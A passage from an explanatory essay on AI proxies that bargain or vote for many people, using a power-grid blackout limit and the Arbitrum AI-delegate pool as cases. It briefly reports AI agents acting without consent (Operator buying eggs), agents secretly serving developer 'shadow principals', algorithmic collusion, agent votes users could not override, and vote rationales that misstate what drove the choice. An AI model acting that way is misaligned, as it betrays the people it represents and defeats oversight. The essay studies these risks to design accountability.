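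But she won't read 200 such explanations carefully. Desai and Riedl recognise that constant requests for confirmation frustrate users. Asking too rarely also causes problems. OpenAI designed its early web agent, Operator, to ask before any significant or irreversible action, but Operator bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31 without consulting him. A proxy should probably ask most often about clauses where an error could kill someone and where it has few of the principal's own answers to rely on.

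### A veto or a binding mandate

The simplest way to protect principals is to let each of them veto any agreement her proxy signs. A veto lets her reject an agreement based on a misreading of her preferences, but she can also use it when she has changed her mind or regrets a fair deal, so the other parties can put little trust in a proxy's promise until she has approved it.

With many principals, vetoes can also block good deals by mistake. If 40 principals must all approve a deal, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting one that suits her, about a third of good deals would fail. In the first grid example, a deal was worth 3 points more to each side than no deal, so each side would lose about 1 point on average from mistaken vetoes. With binding mandates, the worst possible error would take a side from 5 points to 0. Such errors would have to occur in one deal out of five for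 that side to lose as much as it would from mistaken vetoes.

This calculation favours binding mandates for ordinary clauses, but it treats each side as a single party. A patient whose proxy misread her preferences could die even though the hospitals as a group gained from the deal.

A veto also changes how people bargain. A principal could let her proxy extract every concession it can, then refuse to approve the deal unless she gets one more. If the factories expect this, they will hold back a concession for the second round. If both sides hold out, they can deadlock just as two proxies that won't concede can.

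Binding mandates avoid these problems, but they encourage principals to give their proxies very little freedom. A hospital that can't undo its proxy's mistakes might forbid any outage longer than four hours. Its proxy would then have to reject a six-hour limit even if the factories offered to halve the number of outages in return and the hospital would gladly have accepted.

Principals could hold the veto collectively. In the Open Agency Architecture, stakeholders review the chosen policy and might decide by weighted majority. One mistaken refusal then wouldn't block the policy, but a majority could also outvote the dialysis patients. The proportional veto proposed by Dong and colleagues would protect a large enough group of patients, though not a single patient whose proxy had misjudged her preferences.

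A combination looks better than letting either the proxy or the principal always prevail. Before the talks, each principal could list a few clauses that need her personal approval, such as any that would cut power to life-support equipment. On everything else, her proxy's signature would bind her after a short period in which she could object only by showing from the record that the proxy had misread her. Nobody should act on the deal during that period. If the factories have already closed their reserve power stations, reopening the clause may not restore the resident's four-hour limit.

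## What real use shows about accountability at scale

A stored record and an objection period protect a resident who notices that her proxy misread her. They help much less with an error that thousands of proxies share, because each resident sees only her own part of it. So someone must be accountable for the specification as a whole, which means explaining the decision to the people it affects and facing consequences if it turns out badly.

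When a minister sets a blackout limit, one person does all of this. Parliament can question her, she has to explain the limit, and voters can remove her government. When thousands of proxies settle the limit, these duties could fall on four different parties:

| Party | What it could explain | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Her own instructions | Her electricity, whoever made the mistake |
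| Model provider | How it trained the proxies | Customers, or a lawsuit |
| Designer of the bargaining procedure | The rule, the weights and the fallbacks | A contract and a reputation |
| Body that adopts the specification | Why it accepted the result | Office, or a case in court |

The adopting body is best placed to answer to the public because it can refuse the result and people outside the bargain can reach it. But it can give proper reasons only if the provider and the designer have to disclose theirs. Telling a dialysis patient that the proxies agreed on eight hours doesn't explain why eight hours is acceptable.

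In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is sacrificed. A system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet still serve one group to the detriment of another. LaCroix therefore wants institutions that let affected communities, including people who never counted as principals, contest decisions. LaCroix also borrows the problem of non-verifiability from economics, where people can observe something but can't prove it to a court or regulator. A patient might know that her proxy gave in too early but be unable to prove it to anyone who could impose a penalty.

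### Two million positions

Suppose 10,000 people take part through proxies and the specification has 200 clauses. The proxies then hold 2 million positions. If 1 per cent of these are doubtful, 20,000 need human review, which is only two per person. At five minutes per position, the review would take each person ten minutes, or one official about a year.

The workload is manageable, but no principal can see whether the errors are biased in the same direction. Suppose half of the 20,000 doubts concern the clause that allows eight-hour outages. Every principal then has a doubt about that clause, but each sees only her own and may think it's a quirk of her proxy. Only someone who looks at all the doubts together would suspect the model. Even that person would miss any error that the proxies hadn't marked as doubtful.

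As in virtual democracy, averaging over many principals cancels only independent errors. Suppose each proxy typically misjudges the longest outage its principal would accept by two hours, some too high and some too low. If those errors are independent, the average across 10,000 proxies would be off by only about a minute. But if the underlying model also overestimates everyone's limit by half an hour, the average will be half an hour too high, even with a million principals.

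### How often models make the same mistake

Using proxies from several companies may not solve this, because different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

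Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, shared errors may therefore become rarer but harder to avoid by switching provider.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, almost everyone would get at least one interview, but with language models about 20 per cent of applicants got none. A patient with unusual needs could be in a similar position if every available proxy overlooked the same need.

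*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If the three models' errors are of similar size, averaging their forecasts would cut the typical error by only about 8 per cent, compared with 42 per cent if their errors were independent.

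*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

These tests use questions that have a correct answer. Only the patient can say what she can tolerate, so measuring shared errors about preferences requires asking people. There is still good reason to expect such errors, because nearly all the digital twins that Peng's group tested gave answers that were too trusting of technology.

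### Shadow principals

An error that all the proxies share might also be deliberate. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an agent serves while it appears to work only for its user. They worry that users may not see this influence and believe they have exclusive control. People with fewer skills and resources are more exposed, because they have to use a standard commercial agent as supplied. A better agent can increase the danger, because its user comes to trust and depend on it.

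A shadow principal, such as a provider with a stake in the result, could change the outcome while betraying each resident only slightly. If the provider moved every proxy's limit by 15 minutes, no resident would notice, but the limit for the whole grid could move by the same amount.

Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, argue that an agent must have its user's authority and be loyal to that user, and that alignment by a company with no duty of loyalty is not enough. They want people to be able to choose their own agents and have those agents deal with any platform. This is a good remedy for deliberate influence, because rival providers are unlikely to want to bias their agents in the same direction, but a weaker one for honest mistakes, which the measurements show rivals share.

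Proxies could also fail together by colluding. In economists' simulations, some pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. Those algorithms played simple pricing games repeatedly, so the results don't show that proxies would collude over a blackout limit. Collusion would also be hard to recognise. Two proxies built on the same model might quickly settle on whatever that model treats as reasonable, and an observer could mistake this for collusion.

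### AI delegates at Arbitrum

The most detailed record of AI delegates in real use comes from Arbitrum, a blockchain network. Its users govern it through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote on proposals with tokens. Members with more tokens have more votes, so wealthier members have more power, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out.

Turnout in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) is poor. In *A Value-Based Delegation Framework For Inclusive Community Representation*, Droll, Kaushik and Messias cite a finding that only 1 per cent of users vote frequently. Many DAOs let members lend their votes to a human delegate, but members may choose someone who is merely popular or visible. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) proposes using voting records and forum discussions to check whether delegates share the interests of the people who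 chose them.

In September 2024 Arbitrum's members lent the voting power of 7 million tokens for one year to a pool run by a project called Event Horizon. The pool could not spend the tokens. Anyone could get a free pass to vote inside the pool, which then cast all its votes as a block. The aim was to give tens of thousands of small holders a reason to take part.

According to Event Horizon's forum updates (2024), only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal during the first six months, although the project had predicted a few thousand. Its team concluded that people wanted a voice but didn't want to read long forum threads and sit through calls, so it gave each user an AI agent. Users spent under two minutes answering a few questions, and their agents then read the proposals and the debates about them, voted, and recorded a reason for each vote. Within two weeks, the number of voters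 per proposal rose to about 150.

Event Horizon also stopped letting people vote directly after someone had apparently used many identities to sway the pool. Users who wanted to decide for themselves had to tell their agents how to vote, and one user reported that every attempt to override an agent's vote failed. The team also began tracking users' internet addresses, gave itself access to all their conversations with agents, and kept the power to freeze suspicious agents. These were reasonable measures against fraud, but they let the operator read every principal's instructions and switch off her representative.

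The team also offered to make the pool abstain whenever it was likely to decide a contentious vote. That would have protected Arbitrum from a faulty pool, but the pool's users would have had a say only when their votes made no difference.

Most complaints were about the mandate. Members had lent the votes to bring more people into governance, and nobody had asked them whether AI agents could use those votes instead. In the debate over what to do with the pool, the delegate SEEDGov pointed out that barely 18 individuals had voted in December, while 187 agents were now active, and asked who was controlling the agents.

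In May 2025 another delegate organisation put the matter to a vote with L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. Members could keep the pool at 7 million votes, cut it to 100,000 or take everything back. They chose the cut, and an update reported that the return of the other 6.9 million tokens had begun. Event Horizon had supported the proposal, and its own pool preferred the cut to no change by 189 votes to 25. The pool may have voted this way because the agents' users were fair-minded or because the operator's view had influenced the agents, and the vote totals aren't enough to tell which.

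Accountability worked fairly well here. Event Horizon answered its critics in public, gave reasons for the change, and lost nearly 99 per cent of its borrowed votes. But this happened because members outside the pool held most of the voting power and had kept the right to take their votes back. If proxies had held most of the votes, they would have been deciding whether proxies should keep those votes. If proxies negotiated a safety specification for everyone, nobody would hold votes outside the pool unless the organisers arranged it.

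Agents that vote automatically can also meet a quorum, the minimum number of votes that makes a decision valid, when hardly anyone is paying attention. A quorum is supposed to show that enough members cared to take part. Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum for important votes, and one delegate who had at first disliked the agents wanted to leave all 7 million votes with them so that those votes would still count.

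Even this case is quite different from bargaining over safety. The agents chose among options that other people had written, and they made no offers. Event Horizon published no measurement of how often the agents voted as their users would have.

### Replays and plans

Other evidence from blockchain governance comes from replaying old votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a test by Capponi and colleagues in which AI agents voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and agreed strongly with the human outcomes. *DAO-AI* (2025) scores an AI voter by the share of voting power and the share of individual voters that chose the same option as the AI, then compares its score with the median human voter's.

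These scores reward an agent for siding with the majority. If nine in ten proposals pass, an agent that always votes yes will agree with the outcome 90 per cent of the time without representing anybody. An agent that accurately represents a minority ought to score badly.

Some uses exist only as plans. House of Stake, which governs the NEAR blockchain, listed autonomous voting as a potential capability of an assistant that a contributor was preparing to build. No votes had been delegated to the assistant. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that people have explored community governance of decisions about AI alignment but have not put it into practice. It attributes this to the difficulty of combining many groups' values and the centralised structure of AI companies. Both would also hinder proxies that bargain over a specification.

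### Advisers to shareholders

Company shareholders have delegated votes on a large scale for much longer. An investment fund may have to vote on questions at thousands of companies, so many funds buy recommendations from firms called proxy advisers. Two of these, ISS and Glass Lewis, have long dominated the American market. Critics complain that some funds follow the recommendations almost automatically, so one adviser's mistake or bias can move votes at many companies at once. AI representatives that share a base model have the same problem, although proxy advisers are firms with human analysts.

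American law keeps fund managers responsible for their votes. A manager who follows an adviser must still vote in the clients' interest, and mutual funds must publish their votes. An investor who dislikes the votes therefore knows who is responsible and can move her money. Residents could also use published votes to see who is responsible, but they can't move to another grid. People with savings in a fund also rarely choose its votes themselves, so they have little say in how it votes even though they know whom to blame.

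### Wider participation or nominal consent

Event Horizon makes a serious case for automation by asking whether 10 people voting by hand are better than 10,000 agents that vote as their users would 90 per cent of the time. Suppose 5,500 of 10,000 residents want a strict blackout limit and 4,500 want a loose one. If only 15 randomly chosen residents vote, the loose limit wins about one time in three. If everyone has a proxy that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the strict limit is practically certain to win.

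The argument fails if the errors favour one side. Suppose the proxies are always right about residents who want the loose limit, but wrong about one in ten of those who want the strict one. They are then right 94.5 per cent of the time overall, which is better than before, but the strict limit gets only 4,950 votes and loses. Average accuracy is therefore not enough to justify replacing a small turnout with many proxies.

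Consent is a separate problem. An agent that someone set up in two minutes keeps voting until they tell it to stop. Event Horizon proposed asking users afterwards whether they agreed with the votes, which is a good idea, but it also proposed treating continued use as a sign of satisfaction. People may keep using an agent because they have forgotten about it. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent hardly noticed that it got them worse deals.

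Automation could still widen participation for people who are too ill or too busy to attend meetings. This benefit would be more convincing if the organisers published both the number of proxies and the number of principals who had recently checked or changed a position. Doing so at Arbitrum would have partly answered SEEDGov's question.

### Records, logs and audits

Signed records could link each of a proxy's acts to a responsible person. Beyer (2026), in *Architecture for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, outlines a scheme in which every agent's authority traces back to a human through a chain of delegations. Each delegation specifies what the agent may do, for how long and on what conditions. An agent can't pass on more authority than it has, and if someone revokes one delegation, all later ones in the chain lapse. The record of an action shows who authorised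 the agent and whether it stayed within its limits.

This is one person's draft, due to expire on 3 October 2026, and it doesn't define a working protocol. It avoids global identifiers to protect privacy, so it wouldn't by itself reveal that two agents belonged to the same person. Even if every signature were valid, the signatures wouldn't reveal an error shared by several proxies, because a properly authorized proxy can still misrepresent a person's preferences.

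Published bargaining logs would help outsiders look for such patterns. Like audited training, a full log would reduce principals' privacy somewhat, so the organisers could publish totals for each clause and let sworn auditors see the rest. The reasons agents record for their votes may be unreliable, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with what produced its choice.

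Nobody can read 2 million positions, so auditors will want to use another language model. But Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. An AI auditor could therefore approve the errors it shares with the proxies.

Asking a random sample of principals is a better way to find shared errors. Suppose residents' usual views on a clause are evenly split, and people go against their own usual view 15 per cent of the time. If auditors ask 400 principals about the clause, even perfect proxies will disagree with about 60 of them. About 30 of those proxies will have accepted the clause when their principals reject it, and about 30 will have done the reverse. If 45 of the 60 had accepted it instead, the proxies would probably share an error, since chance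 would produce a mismatch at least that large in that direction less than once in 10,000 times. Checking all 200 clauses this way takes 80,000 answers, or an average of eight per principal.

A random sample can miss small groups. If 50 of the 10,000 principals are on home dialysis, a sample of 400 will include about two of them, so the auditors should question all 50 separately. The auditors also need to write their own questions. If they reuse the wording that misled the proxies, principals may repeat the same misleading answers.

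Auditors can find a problem, but somebody must have the power to act on it. One option is an assembly of a few hundred people, chosen by lot, with extra places for those most at risk. Before the talks, it could set limits that no proxy may trade away. Afterwards, it could hear the auditors and recommend that the adopting body accept the specification or send it back. ARIA is funding work on specifications that people reach by deliberation. The assembly would have trouble judging 200 clauses that affect one another, and it would depend on whoever wrote its briefings. But its members could question the provider and the designer in public, which thousands of separate principals can't do.

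Proxies could still help the assembly as simulations, which is how Jarrett and colleagues intend theirs to be used. They train the proxies to imitate people, biases included, rather than to be truthful or transparent, so they don't offer them as "substitutes for human accountability". They say that if someone uses simulated discussions to improve a procedure, real people must evaluate the result. For a power grid, proxies could run the negotiation thousands of times under different rules to show the assembly which clauses repeatedly fail and which groups repeatedly lose. The assembly could then question members of those groups before the adopting body makes a decision.
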